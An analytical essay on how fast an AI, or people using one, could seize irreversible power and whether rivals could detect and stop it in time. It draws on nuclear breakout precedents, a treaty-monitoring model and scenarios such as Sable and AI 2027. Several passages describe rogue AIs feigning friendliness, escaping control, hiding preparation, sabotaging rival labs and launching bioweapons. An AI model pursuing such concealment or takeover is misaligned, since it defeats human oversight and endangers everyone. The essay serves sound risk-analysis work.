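# How fast an AI could seize decisive power, and how fast rivals could stop it

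## What a decisive power grab is, and why its speed matters

A power grab here means an attempt by an AI system, or by people using one, to gain control that others cannot reverse. Researchers worried about this well before today's language models. The best-known treatment is *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead of everyone else to dictate the future. A common reply is that other capable AIs, companies and states would notice the attempt and stop it. Whether they could depends a good deal on how long a grab takes and how long they need to respond.

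### Having the power and using it

A successful power grab requires what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority in technology and other respects great enough to allow "complete world domination". Whoever holds that advantage might use it to create what he calls a singleton. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of his chapter for an online reading group, defines a singleton as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

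The owner of a decisive advantage might also not use it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), which corrects his own earlier argument, Daniel Kokotajlo points out that a faction able to take over the world could be too cautious or too ethical to try, or could try and fail through bad luck. The usual historical example is the few years after 1945 when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that it mostly failed to press its advantage, and it then lost the monopoly. It isn't clear that this advantage was decisive. One commenter under Grace's summary observed that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a human group to use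 a decisive advantage. One plausible reason is risk aversion. A government facing equal chances of world dominance and its own destruction would probably decline the bet, but an AI might not.

A grab can begin before the grabber has a decisive advantage, because the early moves may create that advantage. For example, the leading AI could break into rival laboratories' computers and quietly corrupt the models in training there. Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), considers this the most obvious and rapid route, and it would turn a modest lead into a very large one without a physical attack. The moment to watch is therefore the point of no return, after which rivals can no longer reverse the grab. That point may come long before anyone appears to rule the world, and Kokotajlo eventually shifted his attention from decisive strategic advantage to points of no return.

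### The many-AIs argument

Sam Altman gave an early version of the reply in December 2015, when he and others launched OpenAI to make AI freely available. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". In the interview, which Alexander quotes, Altman answered that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that he expected the same of AI: "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought this far more likely than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

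Written out as premises, with "rivals" meaning everyone who could stop the grab (other AI systems, AI companies and states), the argument runs:

1. Many actors hold AI of comparable strength.
2. A power grab produces signs that others can observe.
3. Rivals notice those signs in time.
4. Rivals can and will act effectively against the grab.
5. So the grab fails.

There is decent support for the claim that many actors will hold comparable AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote a guest section for Grace's summary, argues that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a technological edge still does research more slowly than everyone else put together. On his rough figures, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest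 of the world, which he calls conceivable but unlikely. (Another commenter replied that a grabber needn't match the whole economy if it can target the part that matters, such as the world's armies.)

Even when many AIs are in use, most may come from a few developers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a figure of 88% for the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in businesses' language-model use through programming interfaces in 2025. Copies of one model at many firms may share a flaw and fail together. Holden Karnofsky goes further in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He writes that if AI systems have goals different from ours and coordinate with each other, a balance of power among their human owners doesn't help, and the total strength of AIs against humans is what matters. The conclusion follows from those conditions, but the essay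 assumes the coordination, so it gives no reason to think that systems from competing developers would side with one another.

Karnofsky guesses that there would be some signs of a power grab, but he worries that they wouldn't give rivals much time. In civil wars and revolutions, people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. Some preparation also comes before the first detectable sign, meaning the first event that a watching rival could in practice notice. This hidden phase may be short or very long, and if everything important happens during it, premise 2 holds only in a useless sense.

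Rivals may have a motive to stop a power grab. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities called A-corps through which AI agents could hold assets, argues that AIs that profit from trade and legal order have their own reason to thwart rogue AIs (AI systems that their developers no longer control and that pursue aims the developers did not intend). Millidge gives a strategic reason. In multiplayer games like *Civilization*, the strongest player rarely snowballs to victory because the others see the threat and gang up, and a leader who could beat any one opponent usually can't beat several at once.

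But rivals may want to stop a power grab and be unable to, and Millidge mentions two things that could break the pattern. If attack is much easier than defence, one rogue system could do immense damage or take over, however many well-behaved systems surround it. Slow communication could also break it. Coalitions form easily in games partly because players can talk to each other instantly, and he thinks the balancing effect was weaker among historical states because they could not.

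Premises 3 and 4 both depend on speed. In premise 3, "in time" means before the point of no return. Premise 4 implies the same condition, since even an excellent response fails if it comes too late. Rivals need detection time, which runs from the first detectable sign until one of them notices it, and then response time, in which they work out who is responsible, decide what to do and do it. The grabber needs to reach the point of no return before rivals finish responding, a condition the next section states exactly.

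Alexander argued in 2015 that a government would probably step in if it noticed someone becoming even a quarter as powerful as itself, so a private AI user could overpower it only by moving "too quickly for the government to notice or respond to". He added that if AIs can do that, we are back in a world where AI capability itself explodes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which is sceptical of Bostrom, similarly argues that his case needs AI to become vastly superhuman within days or hours, because only then do existing institutions have no time to check it. Both arguments link a fast power grab to a fast rise in AI capability, but one can happen without the other.

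### Takeoff, lead and the length of a grab

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Bostrom sorts the possibilities into three classes, which *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's summary of his preceding chapter, lists as follows:

- a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years
- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard further improvement is ("recalcitrance"). Past what he calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so every improvement increases the effort behind the next one. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely. Grace was unconvinced, largely because it is unclear why one project should come to supply most of its own inputs while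 the rest of the world is still contributing.

The meanings of these terms have shifted since 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of the kind of takeoff people had come to call "slow". He predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, then at most one more year to significantly superhuman AI. That is moderate on Bostrom's scale, and Davidson himself considers "slow" a misnomer. Anyone who reads that a takeoff will be slow should therefore check whether the writer means a few years or several decades.

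A project's lead is how far ahead it is of the next project, measured in time. In Grace's summary of Bostrom's historical examples, leading technology projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. How much advantage a lead gives depends on the speed of the takeoff. Millidge argues that a leader can pull decisively ahead only if its capability doubles in much less time than the length of its lead. If two projects follow the same path, the leader is *L* months ahead and capability doubles every *T* months, then the leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead and a three-month doubling time, the leader is four times as capable. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead contains thirteen doublings and makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable. This calculation treats capability as one number, which is a simplification. Writing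 in January 2026, Millidge estimated that training a successor model takes three to six months, and inferred that a leader in a moderately close race would get through few rounds of self-improvement before others caught up. He allowed that an AI able to learn continuously, without retraining, might improve faster.

Kokotajlo first argued that a 30-year technological lead was enough for world domination during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should then be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common. He explains in his review that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which speeds up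 both cars, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a shared takeoff is therefore nearly as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still held that a three-year lead would be enough, but gave up his argument that someone would probably keep one.

The part of a power grab's duration that matters most for the many-AIs argument is the takeover window, the time from the first detectable sign to the point of no return. Its length depends on what the grabber has to do. Millidge thinks an attack with a biological weapon could plausibly be prepared in weeks to months, while accumulating political influence is constrained by election cycles that last years. These differences would exist at any speed of takeoff.

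An AI takeoff and a power grab can take very different lengths of time, as two invented examples show. Suppose AI improves gradually over thirty years, and one company's systems come to run most of the world's power grids, payment networks and military logistics. One weekend, those systems lock everyone else out. The takeoff is slow, but the grab takes two days. Now suppose an AI on a single company's servers goes from human-level to vastly superhuman in three days, but has no factories, soldiers or land. It needs eight months to acquire enough of them, and because its purchases and recruiting are visible from the first week, rivals have nearly all that time to respond.

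The three durations interact. If the grab takes longer than the lead, the grabber will face rivals with AI as good as its own before it has finished, so the lead is a rough deadline. A fast takeoff can also shorten the grab by giving the grabber better weapons or hacking. But a short lead doesn't guarantee safety if the grab takes only a weekend.

### Two kinds of grabber

So far "the grabber" has meant either a rogue AI acting against its developers' wishes or a company or state using an AI it controls. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds the same split in what experts predict. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligent AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace of progress but expect the AI to escape its operators' control.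 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the same distinction in international relations. A state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, and so could an AI that escaped control.

A rogue AI would have a large supply of labour from the start. Karnofsky estimates that whoever builds the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 and depends on a particular model of training costs, so only its rough size is informative. But the AI would own no buildings or servers, and if its intentions became obvious early, humans could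 attack or shut down the few places that house most of the machines. Karnofsky therefore expects it to start by getting property safe from shutdown, perhaps by recruiting human allies to rent it or by faking normal work on a company's own servers. This would take time, and the AI would have strong reason to do it during the hidden phase.

A state, unlike an AI, starts with territory, an army, tax revenue and the legal right to do many threatening things openly, and nobody can shut it down. But other states watch it constantly, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

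A company falls somewhere in between. It has money, computers and lawful control over its own AI, but it is also under some government's jurisdiction. Christiano, commenting under Grace's summary, thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to take the world's resources without serious repercussions. He does accept, in a remark that Kokotajlo quotes, that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war. Kokotajlo replies that the company need not fight its government, because small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictures a firm capturing the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, with "maybe some skullduggery". He also usually imagines that AIs the company built or bought have already taken over the company. The rogue AI would then start with the firm's money, servers and legal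 standing, and would have much less to acquire in secret.

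## The timing condition: when rivals are fast enough

Rivals have to stop a power grab during the takeover window, after the first detectable sign has ended the hidden phase and before the point of no return. In that time they have to detect the sign, attribute it (work out who is behind it), decide what to do, and act. They succeed only if

detection time + attribution time + decision time + action time < takeover window

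and only if the action is strong enough to stop the grab. A government that seizes half of a rogue AI's servers in time has met the timing condition and may still lose.

The window depends on the rivals as well as the grabber. If nobody tracks who buys data centres, a suspicious purchase belongs to the hidden phase. Once somebody starts checking, the same purchase becomes the first detectable sign, and the window gets longer even though the grabber has changed nothing. The point of no return can also move, because rivals who can cut off electricity to a whole region can reverse a grab at a stage when weaker rivals could not.

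### A worked example

Suppose a rogue AI spends a year quietly earning money, then starts buying computing capacity through shell companies. The purchases appear in public registers. After three months of buying, it will have machines in too many countries for anyone to shut them all down. An analyst notices the pattern after two months. Investigators then need two weeks to trace the shell companies to the AI, governments need two weeks to agree on a response, and police need a month to seize the machines. The response would therefore finish four months after the purchases began, a month too late to stop the AI.

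Rivals need to cut more than one month from their response time, and only one of their four steps is long enough for that. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Single change | Rivals' total | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 3 months | Too late |
| Attribution takes no time | 3.5 months | 3 months | Too late |
| Decision takes no time | 3.5 months | 3 months | Too late |
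| Action takes no time | 3 months | 3 months | Just too late |
| Detection takes three weeks | about 2.7 months | 3 months | In time |
| Rivals can spot a sign that comes six weeks earlier | 4 months | 4.5 months | In time |

Even governments that could agree instantly would lose here, because they would find out too late. With other numbers, a different step would matter most. If detection took a week and governments then took three months to agree, better monitoring would barely help.

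The sum also assumes that rivals act in sequence, but some steps could overlap. Police could prepare the seizures while investigators were still tracing the shell companies and ministers were still talking. If attribution and decision fit inside the month of action, the total falls to three months, which is still just too late. Slowing the AI down might help more. If banks froze the suspicious payments before anyone knew who was behind them, and this delayed the AI by five weeks, the window would grow to more than four months and the original slow response would work. But if the AI sped up and finished in two months, the steps after detection would use up the whole window, and even instant detection would not let rivals stop it.

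Real detection times vary, and rivals might notice the purchases on the third day or never. Suppose they have the same chance of noticing on each day, with an average wait of two months. The remaining steps take two months, so rivals win only if they notice within the first month. The probability of that is 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39%, even though on average they notice a month too late. To win 90% of the time, they would need to cut the average wait to about 13 days.

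### The nuclear precedent

Arms controllers have long compared how fast a state could build a bomb with how fast others could stop it. Their usual measure is breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which set out the framework of the Iran deal in April 2015, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal was to lengthen this window to at least one year, for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) from about 19,000 to 6,104 and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg.

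They chose a year because the United States judged it long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response, as Michael Eisenstadt explained in a research note for the Washington Institute (2015). He expected inspectors to detect a breakout at Iran's declared sites within one to two weeks, which would have left around fifty weeks to decide and act.

François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Tehran, doubted that the extra months were worth much. "If it can't make it in two months, why would it succeed in six?" he asked of the international community, as quoted in The National Interest's *Iran Talks*. He has a point if governments fail to respond because they don't want to. Extra time helps only when the response itself takes time, for example because a coalition has to agree on sanctions or move forces into place. The think tank CNAS accordingly argued that early detection had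 to come with the will and capability to act effectively, including with military force.

Breakout time covers only producing the material. Turning it into a weapon takes longer, but Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the final assembly is hard to observe because it can happen in small laboratories. Enrichment usually needs large facilities or gives off detectable traces. Breakout time therefore in effect ended at the last stage that outsiders could reliably watch, well before Iran would have had a usable bomb. Rivals of an AI might sensibly treat the last stage they can see as their deadline too, even if the true point of no return comes later.

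The window for stopping an Iranian bomb later closed almost completely, and much of this happened in public. From July 2019, inspectors verified that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that US officials put breakout time at as little as one week in March 2022, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025. Even the one to two weeks that Eisenstadt had allowed for detection would then have been too long. A State Department official estimated in 2022 that building the weapon itself would take about another year. Still, rivals who can't count on responding in time have a reason to strike early. American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although a public US assessment that year held that Iran was not building a weapon. The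 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then withdrew its inspectors, and the present state of the programme is unclear.

Iran's route resembles what a brief from Brandeis University calls creeping out, the gradual expansion of declared facilities while inspectors watch. The brief contrasts it with breaking out (an open race for the bomb) and sneaking out (enriching at secret sites). Creeping out complicates the timing condition because rivals detect every step, but no single step seems to justify a drastic response. Sneaking out is worse because much of the work is hidden. The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared sites, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government had thought secret ones more likely. Eisenstadt gives several cases of late discovery, including a Syrian reactor that the United States learned about only in 2007, when it was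 nearly complete.

The IAEA has also had to quantify timely detection. It starts with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb (8 kg of plutonium, for example). It then estimates conversion time, the time needed to turn that material into metal weapon parts. The table compares these estimates with the detection goals in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

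| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as pure compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps these conversion times, which assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, including the workshops and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The agency therefore plans as though all the hidden preparation were done and only the conversion remained. An AI safety planner could likewise ask how long it would take an AI to seize power if it had already finished all the preparation it could hide.

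Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, objected that the IAEA's detection goals were too slow. He checked the shortest conversion time against history and found it reasonable, since Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month detection goal is therefore longer than the shortest conversion time. Even detection within ten days would leave no time for the IAEA's staff to report to its board, the board to report to the UN Security Council, and governments to apply pressure before the conversion was complete.

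The IAEA's system is also meant to deter states through the risk of early discovery. Deterrence can work even when discovery comes too late to prevent the bomb, because a state with one nuclear weapon still faces sanctions and hostile neighbours. Late discovery deters a decisive power grab much less, because rivals can no longer punish the grabber once it has passed the point of no return.

### Gan's model of a pause between two AI powers

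The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), applies the same reasoning to a treaty between two AI powers. Gan's example is Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The United States and China would pause frontier AI development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and the danger is that the follower secretly keeps improving its AI.

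The leader responds by restarting its own development, and it must do so while it is still ahead. Provided the pause isn't due to end sooner, the condition is

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

where catch-up time is how long the cheating follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Gan starts the clock when the cheating begins, so the detection delay includes any hidden phase. Adding the hidden phase to both sides of the earlier inequality gives the same result. Attribution takes almost no time, since there is only one other country to suspect.

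From the start of the pause, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its lag. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means copying ideas the leader has already developed. In Gan's baseline, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so the follower covers the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant research speed *a*, initial gap *G* and diffusion rate *δ*, catch-up time is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*.

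If the follower starts cheating after a year of honest pausing, it needs only 8.61 months to catch up. After two years, it needs 5.74. The gap between the two countries' AI doesn't change during the pause, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so each side's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats after one year therefore begins with twice the research capacity it had when the pause began. Catch-up time falls by less than half because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

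A fixed standard for detection will therefore go out of date. Suppose the treaty requires each side to be able to detect cheating within a year. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

Gan also calculates a critical window of 6.89 months, which is easy to misread as the time a country needs to respond. It is the shortest window in which the two countries would still be willing to pay for enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet. The calculation goes as follows:

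- Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and nobody catches it in time. A cheat who is caught ends up in the race, with 1.0.
- Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.
- Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, that buys enough to catch a cheat after 18 months on average.
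- With that much monitoring, the chance of catching a cheat reaches 32% after 6.89 months.

Catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it. The agreement fails sooner if the response is slow. It holds only until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, so the agreement never works at the baseline monitoring cost.

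With a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, this kind of deterrence would still let about 68% of attempts succeed if anyone made them. To catch 90% of cheats within the initial 12-month window, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost them roughly 5.2 each for an agreement worth 1.5. Countries that fear a decisive power grab care about every attempt that succeeds, so they would need either much cheaper monitoring or a much longer window.

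The leader in Gan's game must also want to respond. With the payoffs above it does, because restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But Gan also runs the game with the higher risks of the underlying scenario, where an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader then prefers to let the follower cheat, at least until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable. So a country could detect a breakout in time, know who was responsible, and still reasonably decide not to respond.

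Gan makes clear that the model's inputs are scenario assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgments in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. Figures such as 8.61 months are therefore exact calculations from uncertain inputs. The downward trend is more reliable, because the window shrinks in every variation Gan tries that has a window to begin with. The trend depends on computing power growing during the pause, so a treaty that also froze chip installation should slow or stop the shrinking.

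A follower can also catch up without taking over. In Gan's baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But even if the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, it still reaches the model's most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster once it restarts. Overtaking would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do something irreversible.

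### Safeguards that are already in place

A defence that misses its deadline does not always fail. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the term "control lag" for what results when important changes to AI systems in use come faster than people can assess each one and adapt the safeguards. For example, a company might give its AI agents new tools every two months while its testers need four months to check each set.

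This mismatch does not by itself show that the safeguards are inadequate. Existing restrictions may already cover the new tools, or the company may hold the tools back until the testers finish. The size and nature of the changes matter as well as their frequency. Sienicki and Sienicki start to worry when developers repeatedly release important changes before anyone can assess or constrain their effects.

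The same caution applies to a power grab. The timing condition applies to defences that respond to a sign, whereas a restriction already in force needs no time for detection, attribution or decision. In the worked example, if sellers of computing capacity had always verified who their large customers were, the rogue AI's shell companies might never have bought any, and the four months governments needed to react would not have mattered. But such a restriction blocks only a route that somebody thought of in advance, and a capable AI would look for another. Rivals would then again have to detect, attribute, decide and act within the window.

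## Published estimates: days, months or years

Nobody has measured how long an AI would take to seize power. Published estimates come from arguments and fictional scenarios, and range from one second to several decades. They vary partly because some cover only the final attack, while others start when an AI first works against its developers. In the scenarios below that include a power grab, a rogue AI carries it out, so they offer little evidence about how long a company or state would need.

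### A strike without warning

The shortest figure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he writes that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". In his example, an AI with internet access gets an unwitting person to help it make microscopic machines, which copy themselves, drift around the world, settle in human bodies and strike on a timer.

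The one second covers only the final strike. Yudkowsky gives no figure for the earlier steps, whose length would depend largely on how fast the machines copy themselves. Growing from a thousandth of a gram to a thousand tonnes takes about 40 doublings. That is less than two days at one doubling an hour, or nearly six weeks at one a day, plus travel time. The strike could therefore follow days or months of preparation, all of it hidden if the plan works.

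Yudkowsky puts the point of no return very early, at the first time anyone runs an AI that is capable enough to kill everyone and has the wrong aims, because people can't learn from that mistake and try again. Rivals might still destroy the machines if they found them while there were few, but in his scenario they have no reason to look.

This result depends on three assumptions. AI ability has to pass human ability quickly and by a wide margin. Yudkowsky's precedent is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that overtook all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. The AI also has to be able to build what it needs without human industry, and its rivals have to be behind. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. But if a takeover finishes within a few weeks, the many-AIs argument fails because its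 first premise, that many actors hold AI of comparable strength, is not yet true.

Yudkowsky applies the same deadline to well-meaning developers. He argues that whoever first builds a powerful AI safely would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he says he does not advocate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. That would come close to a power grab by people using an AI. He notes that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at it, "because people will notice", so he does think a clumsy grab would be visible.

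Another objection comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. It responds to the "same second" line by arguing that an AI which killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too. The AI would still need people to run power stations and make chips. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this problem because his AI first acquires machines that make human infrastructure unnecessary. The disagreement is therefore about whether something small and easy to hide could replace an industrial economy. If the AI needed ordinary factories and robots, its preparation would take far longer and be much harder to conceal.

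### What fills the months and years

Yudkowsky has also described a much slower scenario. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares imagine an AI called Sable, built by a company called Galvanic. Its first run lasts sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs. *Differences between the Sable scenario*, AI in Context's notes on how its video retelling differs from the book, quotes the book as comparing this to fourteen thousand years of human thought. By morning Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem still unsolved when the book came out, but it keeps the proof secret to avoid attention.

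SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the durations that follow:

- Sable escapes, then spends two months quietly collecting money, computers and human helpers.
- After three more months its main worry is rival AI projects, and it sabotages the companies it can reach. Some military laboratories stay out of reach because their networks have no outside connection.
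- Soon afterwards an engineered disease breaks out. Six months later it has killed 10% of humanity, and resistance to replacing workers with AI has disappeared.
- Two further years pass as the disease returns and robots replace the dead.
- Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to improve itself and becomes superintelligent.

The stated intervals before that last step add up to 35 months, which fits the three years. The hidden phase lasts about five months, and the outbreak is the first detectable sign. In terms of the timing condition, detection is almost immediate but attribution never happens. The authorities arrest a researcher whose own AI appears to have warned him against the work, and governments then devote every GPU in the world to a smaller version of Sable because it can design cures. The story doesn't date its point of no return, but it plausibly falls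 in the first six months of the epidemic, when people hand Sable the computers and the jobs.

It takes three years largely because Sable can't safely make itself smarter. Retraining might change its aims, so it faces the same alignment problem as its makers. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario", and that Sable could plausibly have gone straight from its first night to superintelligence. In the story, the superintelligent Sable needs about a week to develop its first molecular factories, which then double in number as often as once an hour. The direct route might therefore take a few weeks. *Resources for Part II*, on the same site, adds that the scenario isn't a prediction, so the three years shouldn't count as Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate.

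Bostrom puts the stages in a different order. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), another of Katja Grace's chapter summaries, lists four phases:

1. Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
2. The AI takes over most of that work, which sets off an intelligence explosion.
3. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it needs to.
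4. It acts openly.

Sable prepares in secret in order to become superintelligent, whereas Bostrom's AI is already "strongly superintelligent" when it starts preparing, a phrase from his book quoted in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020). It may also have what he calls superpowers in fields such as hacking, persuasion and strategy, meaning abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. Such an AI would presumably need less time to prepare than Sable. The summaries give no length for the last two phases, so the total depends on the takeoff, which Bostrom thinks will probably last between minutes and years, and on an unknown period of preparation.

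In Bostrom's scenario, an AI that could still lose has strong reason to keep pretending, so the point of no return should come no later than its first open move. Rivals would therefore get their first clear sign too late to stop it. The many-AIs argument has to apply earlier, during the intelligence explosion. If other AIs keep pace then, no single system ever outmatches everyone else combined.

The covert phase could in principle be very long. The essay *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, published by IAI, argues that an AI that doesn't age can plan over periods humans hardly consider, and might prefer waiting to attacking quickly. This works only if waiting is safe. If Yudkowsky is right that five competitors would arrive within two years, an AI that waited twenty years would face many rivals, and one might uncover its plans or act first. The AI would therefore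 have to deal with its rivals before it could wait.

That is roughly what happens in the most precisely dated scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. They wrote two endings, and in the one where the race continues the sequence is as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's Agent-4 secretly works against the company. The safety team finds signs of this within the month. |
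| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials. This is "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of control. |
| 2028 | AI-run factories multiply, and by the end of the year they make a million robots a month. |
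| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange to be replaced by a single system that shares the aims of both. |
| Mid-2030 | Having infected almost everyone unnoticed, the AI triggers a biological attack that kills most people within hours. |

In this scenario, about two years and nine months pass between the first misbehaviour and the attack. The hidden phase lasts a few weeks at most, and the takeover window about three months. The remaining two and a half years come after the point of no return. During that time, people can see the factories and robots and have approved them, and the AI hides only their purpose.

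The rivals in this story are fast enough to stop the takeover. They notice, identify the culprit and vote within a month or so, and even in December Agent-5 avoids an open coup because humans could probably still "pull the plug". The committee lets Agent-4 continue because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Gan's model has a similar case in which a leader detects cheating and still prefers not to respond. DeepCent's own AI understands what Agent-5 is doing but makes a deal with it instead of raising the alarm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives only one side AI superpowers.

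Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, so their scenario is better tested than most, but it is still a story. They think AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they describe. If the three-month window changed in proportion, it would last between two and a half weeks and fifteen months. At the short end, a committee that took a month to vote would be too late. The last two and a half years are also flexible, because the AI chooses to wait. It can raise its chance of success by gathering more power, and by 2029 it has no rival to hurry it.

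### Years of decline without a grab

Paul Christiano doubts that failure will look like a sudden takeover by a single AI. In *What failure looks like* (2019) he describes two problems that could overlap. The slower one comes from AI that is good at improving whatever people can measure. It helps companies raise profits, partly by manipulating customers, and helps police forces lower reported crime, partly by suppressing complaints. Human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society is heading. People get richer for a while, so they honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, and most of them may never agree at any one time that it is.

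The second problem ends more abruptly. Some AI systems seek influence, and they behave well as long as that brings them more of it. Christiano's point of no return is when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The failure itself comes later, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems fail and the disruption causes others to fail. It might also be quiet. Military leaders could give an order, find that no system carries it out, and then discover that their emergency response doesn't work either.

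So the unmistakable sign arrives after the point of no return. There are earlier signs, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. But Christiano worries that people who deal well with small failures may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify an expensive response. He gives no total duration, and says he would be worried even with several years to prepare. He also says that if takeoff were fast enough, he would move towards expecting the sudden takeover he otherwise doubts, with much the same problems occurring inside one laboratory. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is thus partly about the speed of takeoff.

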